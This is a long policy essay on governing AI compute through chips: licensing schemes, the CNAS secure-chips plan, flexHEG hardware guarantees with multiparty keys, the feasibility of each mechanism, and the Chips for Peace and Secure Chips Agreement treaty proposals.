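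Every quarter the company sends the authority a nonce and a signed usage report from each chip, and gets back 1,000 licences. In the fifth quarter it sends them for only 800 chips, because it has sold the other 200 to a smuggler. The authority either renews the licences for those 800 or renews none until the company explains itself. The smuggler's customer can get at most 90 days of work from the other 200 chips before their licences run out. That is about 1.6×10^24 operations in total, roughly one three-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The chips then slow to 1% speed, at which all 200 together do as much work as two chips at full speed.

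Those terms would be too loose to constrain a large buyer. A hundred thousand chips with new 90-day licences could perform nearly 8×10^26 operations before the licences lapsed, which is more than it took to train Grok 4. Weekly licences would cut this to about 6×10^25. But a buyer that needs a foreign government's permission every week to run its data centres is in a weak position and may prefer worse chips that need no permission.

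Usage reports would also help when a data centre keeps its chips but rents them to a forbidden customer. They could reveal a large training run, but not who had paid for it.

### The CNAS plan

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a valid licence. Forced updates would let the manufacturer fix flaws in chips it had sold years earlier.

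How strong the module must be depends on the owner, and the report distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner won't go to much trouble to defeat the controls. In a covertly adversarial one, the owner will try if discovery is unlikely. In an openly adversarial one, the owner will try even if others find out. Tamper-evident hardware, on which an attack leaves permanent marks, could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but elsewhere the chip has to resist the attack by itself.

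CNAS therefore proposed starting with existing chips. Firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to those already going to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips would follow, then tamper-proof ones. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of development, mostly to harden the hardware. It didn't expect the module to replace a registry or inspections.

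The recommendations were for the US government. The White House would set up a working group under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. The group would draw staff from the energy, defence and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. NIST would also coordinate research outside the chip companies, for example on tamper-proof enclosures. Another programme would pay outsiders to find flaws, starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of existing chips.

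The Commerce Department would make "advance export market commitments" to get companies to do the work. The idea comes from vaccine policy, in which governments promise a market for a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. Here the government would promise access to foreign customers rather than buy anything itself. It could promise to relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, or not to extend controls to more countries. The Bureau had already invited such ideas in October 2023, when it said it might exempt chips whose hardware could limit the training of large models.

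Meanwhile, the State and Commerce departments would work with the other supplier states on common standards, and later with partners such as Britain and the European Union on reporting rules.

Under this plan, a Chinese hospital might get chips that it can't get now, but the American government would still set the conditions and could change them. It could use the same module to enforce a safety rule or to gain leverage in a trade dispute. A 2024 treaty design that would require such chips in a later phase has to address that problem.

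### Guarantees that several states control

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, tried to design a chip that two rivals could both accept. The design's name is usually shortened to flexHEG. Their co-authors, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor in later versions. All data to and from the AI chip would pass through this second processor, so it could count operations, encrypt results or block a job. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets and blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it.

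The guarantee processor can run many kinds of rules, which could cap the compute or data in a training run, require safety tests during a large run, or encrypt a finished model so that it works only on other flexHEG chips. Limiting the use of stolen models could matter as much as limiting training, since ordinary export controls can't stop anyone from copying a file. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats enforcement as optional, so the processor may instead produce reports that others can verify.

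The design would be open source, and the device would never send information out without its owner's knowledge. Owners could compile updates from published code and run the chips with no outside connection. Petrie and colleagues were building a prototype from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of that for the AI processor, but it didn't meet all their security requirements. They expected the full version to take several years.

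### Sharing the keys

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed that a small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, set the rules for the chips. Each approver would hold a signing key, and the chips would accept a new rule only if every approver had signed it. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new set, a majority of them could extend the old one.

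Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union. If the United States wants a lower limit on training runs and China refuses, the old limit stays. If the United States then refuses to sign anything, China and the European Union can extend the current rules, so the United States can't shut down their data centres. But two approvers acting together could refuse every extension and let the third one's chips lapse. Letting a single approver grant extensions would prevent this but make cheating easier, because a state could sign strict new rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own chips.

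Aarne and Petrie suggest two remedies for the secret extension. Chips could attest which version of the rules they run, or each state's signing key could be stored in a device that will not sign two conflicting versions. The first remedy fails for chips that a government says it has lost, and the second needs more research.

Requiring unanimity also has a drawback, because the approver least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules are. Voting by a large majority would be faster, but if a rule needed 70 votes out of 100, a state with 30 couldn't block one that slowed down its own chips. Major powers would probably insist on a veto, and smaller states might share one key as a bloc. Chips could also fall back on a permanent baseline that let small clusters run anything.

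### Offering a rival guaranteed chips

This would be a different offer to China from the one CNAS had in mind, because China would get advanced chips and a veto over the rules on everyone else's, including American ones. Aarne and Petrie think a military power falling behind in AI might otherwise feel pressure to use its strength while it still can. They also describe an arrangement closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which members follow common safety rules and restrict what they sell to outsiders. A non-member could still buy guaranteed chips if it proved it used them as agreed.

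Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, chips report what they do but don't block anything, and members retaliate if a state breaks the rules or stops reporting. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie think the verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, because if a state openly quits, its rivals can immediately do the same. Under a ruleset, a state could secretly learn to bypass the limits while its rivals' chips stayed restricted, and use its veto to keep them that way. They concede that this danger alone might make a ruleset unacceptable to major states.

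A simple model supports their view that rivals would keep such an agreement. They assume that a state values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power and that breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. A 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe could then be enough to make both sides comply. The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, racing is worth (1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5 times the present balance, where c is the chance of catastrophe. This falls below the value of the present balance when c passes about 11%. A government that valued winning at three times the present balance would keep racing until c passed 56%.

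A state with its own chip factories could also leave the regime gradually by going back to making chips without built-in limits. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading production so that no bloc could make AI chips alone. China would be hard to persuade, because it is investing heavily in its own chip industry to escape this kind of dependence.

### Making the hardware believable

Open-source code doesn't prove that a factory followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals design the enclosure together and justify each choice, which would make it hard to slip in a weakness. If the rivals didn't trust each other enough for that, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. One bloc's enclosure could sit inside the other's. Security might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%.

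Representatives of each bloc would watch the factories, and a party other than the manufacturer would test the processors. Inspectors would also take perhaps one finished device in 1,000 and image its circuits in detail. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be about 10%. This sampling is useful against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but weak against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to extract a model.

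*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of checking a chip from design to fabrication and finds that none is sufficient alone. It recommends combining several and applying the strictest to the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would do the checking, using methods that keep companies' data private, and geopolitical rivals could use the same results. This addresses the distrust more directly than a manufacturer's promise does, but it would require TSMC and its suppliers to open some of the world's most secretive factories to outsiders.

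### What engineers can build, and when

Ansari, of the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms for governing compute through hardware. Administrative and monitoring tools were the most mature, while most of the on-chip mechanisms a treaty would need have no working prototype.

| Mechanism | What it would do for a treaty | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Let inspectors check data centres and factories | Usable now |
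| Chip registry | Show who holds which chips | Near-term engineering |
| On-chip metering | Count the operations in a training run | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Confirm how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| FlexHEG reports | Verify claims without exposing secrets | Needs research |
| Off-switches on the chip | Stop forbidden use | Needs research |
| Multiparty control | Start a large run only if several states sign | Concept only |

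A treaty signed now could therefore rely on inspectors, and soon on a registry, but not on limits built into chips. Ansari takes the CNAS estimate of up to four years for development, adds four more for the new chips to spread, and estimates a total of six to eight years or longer. Work that began in 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034, or later. Ansari estimates that the supplier states' control over chip production would be weakening by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one.

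The new chips may take less than four years to spread. OpenAI expanded so fast between 2023 and 2025 that most of its computing power at the end of that period was less than two years old. But the same growth means that each year of delay adds millions of chips without built-in limits, which governments would have to register, retrofit or wait out.

The chips would also have to resist tampering. Ansari thinks existing techniques could, in principle, stop companies from dodging the rules with software. Well-funded criminals could extract a chip's keys by measuring its power use, and the tiny switches in Petrie's design may have too little room for defences. A state could edit the circuits directly with an ion beam, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips, so it would do better to corrupt the design or the factory. Ansari concludes that the goal should be chips that show evidence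 of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because a state that attacks its own chips would then risk exposure.

These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chip companies may be further along than they say publicly. In March 2026 the US Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking required by the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia didn't confirm this. Tracking is also among the easier functions, and the bill wouldn't necessarily require anything on the chip, since periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy the version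 a House committee passed, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

### Paying for governed chips in poorer countries

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes using governable chips to give more countries access to AI. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised models. According to a 2024 count that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud regions with AI chips.

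Development banks or special funds would subsidise governed chips for public services such as health and farming. Regional bodies under the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur would verify the chips' reports and settle disputes, so rich countries wouldn't do all the checking. Small states could pool their experts, as they already do in the regional registries that hand out internet addresses.

The chips would initially keep a signed log of every training run above a threshold, tie the most capable models to approved installations to prevent copying, and check in at regular intervals. A missed check-in would restrict the chip without shutting it down at once. Licences could work offline in places with poor connections.

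This is a more concrete offer to non-allied importers than a promise of seats on a board, but Gomes gives no funder or budget. The rule against copying would also do little about models whose weights are already public. Gomes acknowledges that people can run smaller versions of these models on ordinary computers, which the scheme doesn't cover.

### Back doors and China's complaint

Governments have put hidden access into chips before. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip of the 1990s was meant to secure communications but let officials read private data. CNAS contrasts it with the security module in Apple's iPhones, which blocks unauthorised software without spying on the owner. To address fears of back doors, CNAS argues that users should know what a chip reports and that it should send nothing in secret. A buyer in a rival state would want more than that assurance, so the flexHEG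 designers insist on published designs and inspected factories.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature, as TRT World (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let someone control them remotely. The summons wasn't itself a penalty, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains. It came about two weeks after Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

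American proposals for chips with built-in controls had thus given China a reason to suspect chips that, by Nvidia's account, had none. The episode suggests that China would reject a chip that the United States could switch off, even if the alternative were no chip. It doesn't show how China would respond to a chip whose rules also needed its signature, because nobody has offered it one.

Gomes cites a warning by Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, that even friendly countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch. The usual response is to divide control of the switch. Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of several major states could keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree to disable it. This would protect any buyer with the support of at least one of those states, including a buyer that broke the safety rules. Under Gomes's proposal, several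 parties would have to authorise any shutdown, every action would be logged publicly, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them. Ansari notes that nobody has yet worked out such an arrangement in detail, and rates remote shutdown as politically speculative even if engineers can build it.

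## Two treaty designs from 2024: Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

Registries and off-switches do little until governments agree who may buy chips and on what terms. Two writers drafted such agreements in 2024. Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI and a former OpenAI employee, published Chips for Peace in July. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had worked on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finished the Secure Chips Agreement in September, but it didn't appear online until July 2025. Both build on the allied export controls and borrow from the nuclear treaties.

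### Three commitments

The name "Chips for Peace" recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations on how countries might share peaceful nuclear technology under international rules. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a similar arrangement for AI, in which each member makes three commitments.

The first is to regulate AI at home. Members would hold frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to common safety standards. The standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or an AI agent that its operators can't control. Regulators would find the relevant developers by monitoring the largest cloud computing users, then have their models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. Only models with such capabilities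 would fall under the agreement, and they could be sold with safeguards or face tighter limits. O'Keefe thought the models of 2024 were not very useful to bioweapon makers, so the standards were meant for later models.

The second commitment is benefit-sharing. States that gain the most from frontier AI would have to fund programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South.

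The third is nonproliferation, which means keeping non-members from getting high-risk models. Members would make developers protect their models from theft, and might require limits built into exported chips. They would also coordinate export controls on chips, and could later extend those controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models.

O'Keefe presents the three as a package because each covers a weakness in the others. Safety rules burden developers, who could escape them by moving to a country without any, so members deny that country chips such as the H100. But a small group of rich states that withholds chips from everyone else will meet resistance, and few other states would have a reason to sign, so the group offers benefits to those that join.

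### From a new CoCom to an open club

O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to look at first like a new CoCom, the Cold War committee that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. The United States already depends on its allies to make the chip controls work. As the controls become more important, those allies may want formal procedures that restrain the more powerful members, in practice the United States.

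CoCom had a fixed enemy, whereas most states willing to accept all its terms could join Chips for Peace. But O'Keefe sets no date or trigger for opening membership. The allies could go on for years with the export controls alone, and a state outside could not tell whether the controls were the first stage of a safety regime or a permanent denial regime.

A central organisation would write the safety standards and national regulators would carry them out, much as they do with the standards of the IAEA or the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would review one another. Powerful states would also use intelligence, diplomacy and their own law enforcement to find and correct lapses. A member that still didn't comply would risk being expelled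 and losing access to frontier chips and software.

Expulsion is a serious threat to importers, which have the least power in the club, but members could hardly use it against a supplier state. If they expelled the Netherlands, for example, they would lose their only source of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

O'Keefe concedes several other problems. Nobody knows whether inspectors can verify compliance at a cost that states will accept, and nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Built-in limits on chips may not withstand a well-funded attacker. Arms control bodies are often short of money. The design also works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that sees AI as a military asset may regulate its leading companies leniently or build its own systems, and getting a government to regulate itself would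 be harder.

### The price of joining

O'Keefe doesn't say how much members should share, and wants the future recipients to help decide. The options include subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, training, and cash. In the podcast interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), he added two reasons why AI may be easier to share than other goods. Many countries could host a data centre that only runs models, because it can be much smaller than one that trains them. Another copy of a model also costs very little to make, whereas a lump of metal from the seabed can go to only one country.

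The interviewer, Kevin Frazier, asked whether the plan was a new form of technological colonialism. O'Keefe took the charge seriously and said it was why the essay puts benefit-sharing before nonproliferation. O'Keefe added that the present course is also unjust, since rich countries stand to keep most of the gains while the whole world bears the risk of a catastrophe. O'Keefe also pointed to competition with China, whose aid comes with fewer conditions, and repeated a saying that China's visits bring a hospital while America's bring a lecture.

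Sastry and colleagues describe many international agreements as deals in which benefits are given in exchange for something. The Nagoya Protocol, for instance, can roughly be read as giving benefits in exchange for genetic resources. In Chips for Peace, the rich members would be giving benefits in exchange for cooperation with safety rules and export controls. This makes sense for a country that smugglers might use as a transit point or that could host large data centres. A country with neither chips nor developers has less cooperation to offer, and would have to rely on the argument from justice. Even so, that 2025 review notes that *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists benefit-sharing among the main incentives for states far from the frontier.

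Two findings in the literature count against relying on benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, so recipients have grounds to doubt large promises. The market may also spread much of the benefit anyway, since prices for using leading models were falling quickly and people in most countries could already use them. If a school in Ghana can get a good model for almost nothing, a treaty that offers the same model adds little. The treaty would then have to offer things the market doesn't supply, such as local data centres or cash.

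### When a recipient leaves

O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave, creating the danger that members had agreed to prevent. The benefits must make the recipient stronger without helping it break the agreement.

Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme is a warning for these designs. Under it, the United States provided heavy water for a research reactor that Canada had agreed in 1955 to supply to India. The reactor, named CIRUS, started up in 1960. According to the Nuclear Museum, it later made most of the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. The National Security Archive records that the agreement with Canada contained minimal safeguards and that India claimed the right to use the technology for "any peaceful purposes", which it took to include explosives. India had therefore not clearly broken its promise.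 Tighter terms might have helped more than a better judgement of India's intentions.

The problem may go beyond careless drafting. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that even seemingly harmless aid, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying a power reactor, made states more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. One difficulty with such a finding is that states that already want a bomb have more reason to ask for help. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal.

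The forms of aid differ in what a recipient could keep if it broke the agreement. The table shows how the main options do on O'Keefe's test, and what would happen if the giver broke the agreement instead.

| Benefit | If the recipient leaves | If the giver breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Access ends at once | The recipient loses everything at once |
| Rented cloud computing | Access ends at once | The recipient loses everything at once |
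| A local data centre with ordinary chips | It keeps the chips | It keeps the chips but gets no newer ones |
| A local data centre with expiring licences | The chips slow down or stop | The chips slow down or stop |
| Model weights | It keeps them and can copy them | It keeps them |
| Training for engineers | It keeps the skills | It keeps the skills |
| Cash | It keeps past payments | It loses future payments |

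The danger posed by a local data centre would depend on its size. If a member received 1,000 H100s to run models for its hospitals, then left and used them for training, the chips would take almost eight years at 40% of full speed to perform 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. With 10,000 chips and fast enough links between them, it would take about nine and a half months. Members could therefore give away small data centres with little worry, but large ones would need expiring licences or a site in another country.

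### When the giver breaks its promise

Cloud access is the safest benefit for a state to share, since a provider can adjust or withdraw it at any time. Dennis and colleagues see that control as a danger to the recipient. A government might run its public services on American models for years and then have to change an unrelated policy to keep them. A powerful state could even restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then demand concessions for lifting the restriction.

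*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) states that a benefit generally requires more trust in the giver if the giver can revoke it. O'Keefe's two requirements therefore conflict. The more firmly members protect a scheme against recipients who leave, the more a recipient has to trust the United States. A package might reduce the problem by combining revocable access to the strongest models with benefits the recipient keeps whatever happens, such as skills, cash and a small data centre.

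Justen suggests other ways to make American promises believable, including treaties ratified by Congress, small reversible steps, and valuable assets that each side deposits with a third party and forfeits if it cheats. These may stop working if one state gains such an advantage from AI that it no longer fears any penalty. Justen also thinks that benefits won't be enough if Washington asks a state to give up something as important as its own advanced AI programme. Washington may then have to share power, for example by giving that state a veto over important decisions about the most advanced American models. Any such bargain carries the risk that states will first speed up their AI programmes to have more to give up.

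### O'Keefe on China and the non-democracies

The essay's last pages leave open whether only democracies could join. O'Keefe thinks the United States should promote democratic uses of AI, but expects its dangers to affect countries regardless of their political systems. China had shown some openness to preventing a catastrophe caused by competition over AI, and was also trying to build a chip industry that didn't need foreign suppliers. If it succeeded, O'Keefe writes, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The essay ends by comparing such cooperation to Cold War agreements between ideological enemies.

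In the interview with Frazier, O'Keefe noted that Chinese companies had surprised many observers by making 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, but still thought most people expected the allied lead to last quite a long time. Japanese companies had made good lithography machines for years and helped develop extreme ultraviolet machines, yet failed to produce one of their own.

This position gives China an incentive to become independent of the suppliers, because the case for admitting it grows as its chip industry improves. Once it is independent, it will need membership less, so the allies would get better terms if they made the offer while China still wanted their chips.

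JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a response from a Harvard law journal, nearly makes this the rule for admission. It recommends including countries that could become technologically independent, even if they aren't like-minded, because those left out might form a rival coalition and start a new cold war. It also argues that the United States would gain from sharing its best technology, even with states that might give nothing back or use it against America, because China could otherwise make the first offer and build its own alliance.

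The argument about rival coalitions is good, because a safety regime that leaves out the other leading AI power can't stop it from training dangerous models. But using that argument to decide who can join would reward countries for their capability rather than their conduct. It would favour China over a well-regulated country with no chip industry, and encourage others to build chip factories to earn an invitation.

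The United States has included non-democracies in its chip diplomacy. Qatar, a monarchy, joined the American-led coalition Pax Silica in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*. But Pax Silica exists to secure AI supply chains, so its membership is weak evidence of whom the United States would accept in a safety regime.

### The Secure Chips Agreement and its agency

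Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, divides the work between two institutions, as the nuclear regime does. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would develop safeguards for frontier AI, check compliance and promote access to the technology. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency hadn't found compliant. This rule follows Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which places restrictions on nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards. A state that lost access could regain it by coming into compliance.

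The agency would examine companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them itself. Trager and colleagues had wanted an international body to certify states and leave companies to national regulators. Belfield sees this as a difference of degree.

The agency would grow out of the national AI safety institutes that several governments had set up by 2024. The institutes would test new models and share their methods, and a series of AI summits would turn common practice into agreed safeguards. The agency would then compare companies' conduct with their promises, and later try remote monitoring and audits of the largest data centres. Belfield expects inspections to come late, as they did for the IAEA, which agreed its model inspection terms only in the early 1970s, at least thirteen years after its founding. To protect trade secrets, inspections could be limited to checking randomly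 chosen chips for tampering.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" had argued that governments didn't agree on the danger, that software is harder to control than nuclear material, and that the IAEA had failed. Belfield replies that model tests will produce evidence about the danger and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. He answers the software objection by pointing out that although a finished model is intangible, training one takes a huge, visible facility. This is convincing for training runs, but other measures, such as better security at the companies, would be needed to prevent the copying of finished models.

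### The four phases

The Secure Chips Agreement would develop out of the export controls in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique ID, and companies report its transfers to a registry from factory to destruction.
2. Members add a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Auditors check random suppliers and data centres.
3. Members require security features on new chips. These could include location checks, limits on the links between chips, remote shut-off, and a lock that opens only when several parties approve a training run.
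4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that don't take part in the IAIA.

Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those reports would have covered most of the important transfers in 2024, but the list is now out of date. It omits AMD, which also sells AI chips, and xAI, the developer of Grok 4. Nvidia's reports would show what xAI bought from it, but xAI would have no duty to report a resale.

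Belfield suggests that members could sell chips with slower links to states that can't buy the normal ones, because such chips are hard to combine into a large cluster. Nvidia has already sold such a chip, the H800, and DeepSeek used it to train R1. The links would have to be much slower than the H800's to prevent frontier training.

The first three phases would improve a denial regime, and only the fourth would begin a safety regime. Governments could stop after the third, which would leave only tighter controls on China. Belfield considers this an advantage because the allies will probably strengthen their controls anyway and can decide later whether to use them for safety. But the possibility of stopping early also gives states outside the alliance a reason to wait before trusting the plan.

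The order of the phases also delays the fourth. By Ansari's estimates, the third phase might not end before the suppliers' control over chip production begins to weaken. The fourth phase needs export licences and a finding by the agency, neither of which depends on new hardware. Belfield calls the path "stylized", and the design does not seem to prevent members from taking the fourth phase before the third.

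### Compute havens

Belfield uses the idea of a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, to explain why a supplier would refuse to sell chips to a country that isn't an enemy. A state adopts safety rules because it fears what an unsafe model could do. If another country attracts developers by having no such rules, the first state loses business and is still exposed to the danger, so it has no good reason to supply that country with chips. Importers would adopt safety rules to keep their access to chips, whether or not they initially agreed with the regime.

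The argument's main strength is that it relies on self-interest rather than generosity. It assumes that the supplier states regulate frontier AI themselves, so Belfield puts domestic regulation first in the paper, with risk assessments before large training runs, reports from data centres and tests before release. The United States moved away from this approach when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. JOLT Digest later pointed out that America had no comprehensive federal law on AI, while China had regulated generative AI since August 2023. Under a strict test of national rules, the United States might itself have counted as a regulatory haven, despite being the main supplier.

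A supplier's companies also profit from sales to a haven and will lobby for those sales. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that lacked effective frontier regulation in 2024 and might resent losing access.

### Why old chips lose their value

AI chips fall behind within a few years, unlike enriched uranium, which a country can store for decades. Belfield argues that this gives suppliers continuing leverage, because a developer that can't buy new chips soon drops out of the competition. Suppliers therefore don't have to recover the chips that a state already has.

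A country that can't buy more computing power can quickly fall behind. If it had matched OpenAI's computing power in 2023 and bought no more, it would have had only 6% as much as OpenAI by 2025.

But a state cut off from new chips can still use its old ones. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. They would need nearly 160 years to perform 2×10^29 FLOP, the size that Belfield thought the largest training runs might reach by 2030. The state therefore can't compete at the frontier, but it can still train a model that was at the frontier a few years earlier. If such a model is already dangerous, or if better algorithms make it so, cutting off supplies comes too late. Belfield says that the scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly, if developers learned to spread training over distant sites, or if adding compute stopped improving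 models.

### How far the uranium comparison goes

Belfield and O'Keefe both compare AI chips to enriched uranium because each is an input that is hard to make and that suppliers can withhold. Belfield supports the comparison by noting that many steps in making AI chips have fewer suppliers than any dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

The count is most accurate for extreme ultraviolet lithography and high-bandwidth memory, and less accurate for packaging, where more firms are adding capacity. It also doesn't measure how long a newcomer would need to catch up. Belfield judged in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. Huawei's small share of shipments in late 2025 fits that judgement so far.

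Belfield also says that the rule would cover only about one in 400,000 chips, and describes the scheme as a high fence around "a very small yard". This is a fair reply to fears that governments would start to license laptops. The share of chips covered is a poorer guide to the economic cost, because those few chips do most of the world's advanced AI work.

O'Keefe is more cautious about the comparison. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, whereas AI chips have many, nearly all of them harmless. O'Keefe told Frazier that uranium is also dangerous to carry around, so people lose little when the state restricts it, but they have a real interest in access to computing power. Refusing to sell a country chips therefore hurts it more than refusing to sell it enriched uranium, which gives suppliers more leverage and everyone else more reason to look for another source.

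Chips also differ physically from uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons use about 90%, and an inspector can measure the enrichment level. But the same H100 can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Inspectors under a chip treaty would have to judge by the number of chips and what they compute, so both designs need registries and monitoring.

Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, took the nuclear precedent to a wider audience in the TIME article *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (Scharre, 2024). He notes that 32 countries run nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons, and he attributes the difference to control over weapons-grade material. Many of the countries with power plants never tried to build a bomb, so the figures probably overstate what the controls achieved.

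Scharre proposes that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States lead a framework under which suppliers sell advanced chips only to countries that regulate computing hardware. An importing country would have to track its chips, know who uses them, and make sure AI training and deployment are safe. Within each country, only authorised data centres could acquire large numbers of chips, and only licensed companies could train the most powerful models. Scientists without their own chips would get access through national clouds and a shared international facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

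A handful of governments could start this, because only Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips and the technology comes from the three leading countries. But most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so any formal treaty would need a special arrangement for it.

Scharre's rule is based on conduct, so China could in principle satisfy it by regulating its data centres. But Scharre also wants the controls to keep the most powerful AI from "adversary nations", terrorists and criminals. These two aims conflict in the case of China, the most important one, unless a country can stop being an adversary by regulating its hardware.

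### An agency without China

Belfield sees an advantage in having all the main AI powers in one agency, since none could then undercut the others on safety. This is unlikely at first because of the general hostility between Washington and Beijing, China's objection to the chip controls, and allied fears of Chinese espionage. Belfield therefore expects an agency of American allies. Its members would be the same countries that apply the export controls, and it could use access to chips to hold them together.

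This creates a problem for the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield concedes that China may see the agreement as hostile but says this is not entirely fair, because the present controls cut China off, while the agreement would give it a path to looser restrictions if its assurances could be verified. The agency would do the verifying, so if China can't join it, China can't get the looser restrictions, however well it regulates its laboratories. The agency could fix this by assessing non-members on request, though someone would still have to persuade China to admit inspectors from an organisation of its rivals.

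Belfield concedes two other objections. The first is that restrictions encourage smuggling, algorithms that need fewer chips, and rival supply chains. Belfield answers that the existing controls already have these effects and that smuggling was small in 2024. The second is that the agreement would divide the world into states that are allowed a dangerous technology and states that are not, a long-standing complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield mainly replies that the existing controls have bipartisan support in the US and will continue in any case, so critics should compare the agreement with those controls, not with free trade.

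### What the allied project offers adversaries

The paper's last proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would pool money and chips to train frontier models. It follows the example of the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and its allies helped to fund. The United States would make the final decisions and host the computing clusters.

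If the project went well, chipmakers might sell it the newest chips first, or even exclusively for a time. This is hard to reconcile with the Secure Chips Agreement, because a country outside the project could pass all of the agency's checks and still be unable to buy the newest chips, at least until the next generation arrived. Since chips lose their value so quickly as they age, the country would lose much of the benefit of complying.

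The project's fifth and last phase concerns adversaries. Belfield thinks the members would be unlikely to invite China in, because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high. He writes that the project, like the Secure Chips Agreement, would continue to keep China from the cutting edge, so China would still get no advanced chips.

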